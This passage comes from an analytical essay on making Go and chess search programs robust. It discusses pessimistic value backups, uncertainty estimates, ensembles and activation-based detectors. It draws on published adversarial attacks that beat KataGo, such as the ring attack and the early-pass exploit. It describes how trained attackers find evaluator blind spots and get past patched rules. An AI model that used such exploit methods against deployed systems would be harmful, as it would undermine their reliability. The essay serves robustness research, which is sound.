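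Whether the penalty helps depends on what share of moves with this pattern are sound. Suppose a share s of them are worth 0.70, like G, and the rest are worth 0.10, like C. Playing one is worth 0.10 + 0.60s on average, which exceeds A's 0.55 only if s is above 75%. Against ordinary opponents, most such moves may be sharp but sound, and rejecting them would lose games. An attacker who sets traps lowers s, which makes the penalty more useful.

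A program can do better if it tracks which player's choice led to each low score. It can avoid its own mistakes after G, but it can't stop the opponent from playing the refutation of C. This difference is recorded in the tree but lost in the list of scores at the root. The interval rules for two-player games would therefore keep G and reject C once the search had found the refutation.

### What an uncertainty estimate would have to detect

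If the search doesn't find the refutation, only the evaluator's uncertainty can lead the program to avoid C. At k = 1, C's uncertainty is 0.02, but it would have to exceed 0.13 for the program to prefer D and 0.17 for it to prefer A. Raising every move's uncertainty by the same amount wouldn't change their ranking, so C's uncertainty has to rise relative to the others'.

Detecting such errors may require distinguishing positions that differ very little. Tseng and colleagues constructed a position on an 11 × 11 board that Black is winning. With 512 visits, the program with the vision transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. Changing a single stone broke a ring of stones in the position, and White's estimated chance fell to 1.7%, which is about right. An uncertainty measure that treats similar boards as equally familiar would probably give both positions the same uncertainty,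 even though the evaluator is badly wrong about only one of them. With 2,048 visits, the estimate for the original position fell to 6.5%, so a modest amount of extra search corrected the error here.

An ensemble of networks would help only if its members didn't share the error, and the evidence on this is mixed. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. This might suggest that the networks make different mistakes, but human players have used the same general strategy to beat both programs. Low win rates can also hide a shared error. Tseng and colleagues' shallow attack won no games against an older KataGo network, yet KataGo's developer found that older networks misjudged the resulting positions too. The older programs may not have played into those positions. To learn whether an ensemble would detect the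 error, researchers would need to compare the networks' evaluations of the same positions.

The network's activations may offer another signal. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on positions with a ring and on nearly identical positions without one. A few channels in the 26th layer differed strongly across the whole board, and training on ring positions changed the same channels. A detector might use this pattern, but it would also have to recognize other weaknesses, including undiscovered ones.

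Rules that don't depend on the network can check a specific point more reliably. To stop the attack that made KataGo end games too early, Wang and colleagues added a rule based on an exact algorithm for identifying territory that is already safe. The attacker then lost all 1,600 evaluation games. But the rule covered only this weakness, and training a new attacker against the program with the rule in place produced the ring attack. The rule also caused errors by forbidding passes in some positions where passing was the best move.

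### Tests against opponents that look for errors

Direct tests of pessimistic backups against attackers are hard to find. The Go experiments come closest, because KataGo already uses some of the relevant methods. In Tseng and colleagues' evaluations, KataGo chose its final move by a lower confidence bound. They also turned on its "useUncertainty" option, which probably gives less weight to scores with a large predicted error. If so, this weighting didn't prevent the attacks.

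The lower confidence bound probably made KataGo somewhat harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues had turned it off in some early training runs, following KataGo's developer, who had found that it slowed progress in self-play even though it made the finished program stronger. Their attackers then did much better in training than in evaluation, where the bound was on. When the researchers turned it on during the fourth of nine rounds, the attacker's win rate in training fell, presumably because KataGo played better. But they changed the version of KataGo at the same time, so the bound may not explain the whole drop. They left the bound on in every later round, and the final attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. But this bound covers search uncertainty, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from penalizing the evaluator's uncertainty.

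*Deep Synoptic Monte Carlo Planning in Reconnaissance Blind Chess* compares versions of Penumbra with a "paranoia" setting, a form of pessimism within the tree that mixes the lowest value a move has received into the score that guides the search. Each version played 250 games against each of several other programs. None of them had trained to exploit Penumbra, so the comparison measures ordinary playing strength, not resistance to attack.

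A direct test would compare two programs with the same network and the same number of visits, one using the mean backup and the other a pessimistic one. Researchers would train a separate attacker against each, with equal computation, and record the evaluator's uncertainty throughout the games. Testing only with an attacker trained against the mean backup would make the pessimistic backup look too good, just as KataGo's extra training looked too good until it faced the next attacker. An attacker trained against the pessimistic program can learn to avoid positions where the uncertainty is high and look for errors where it is low.
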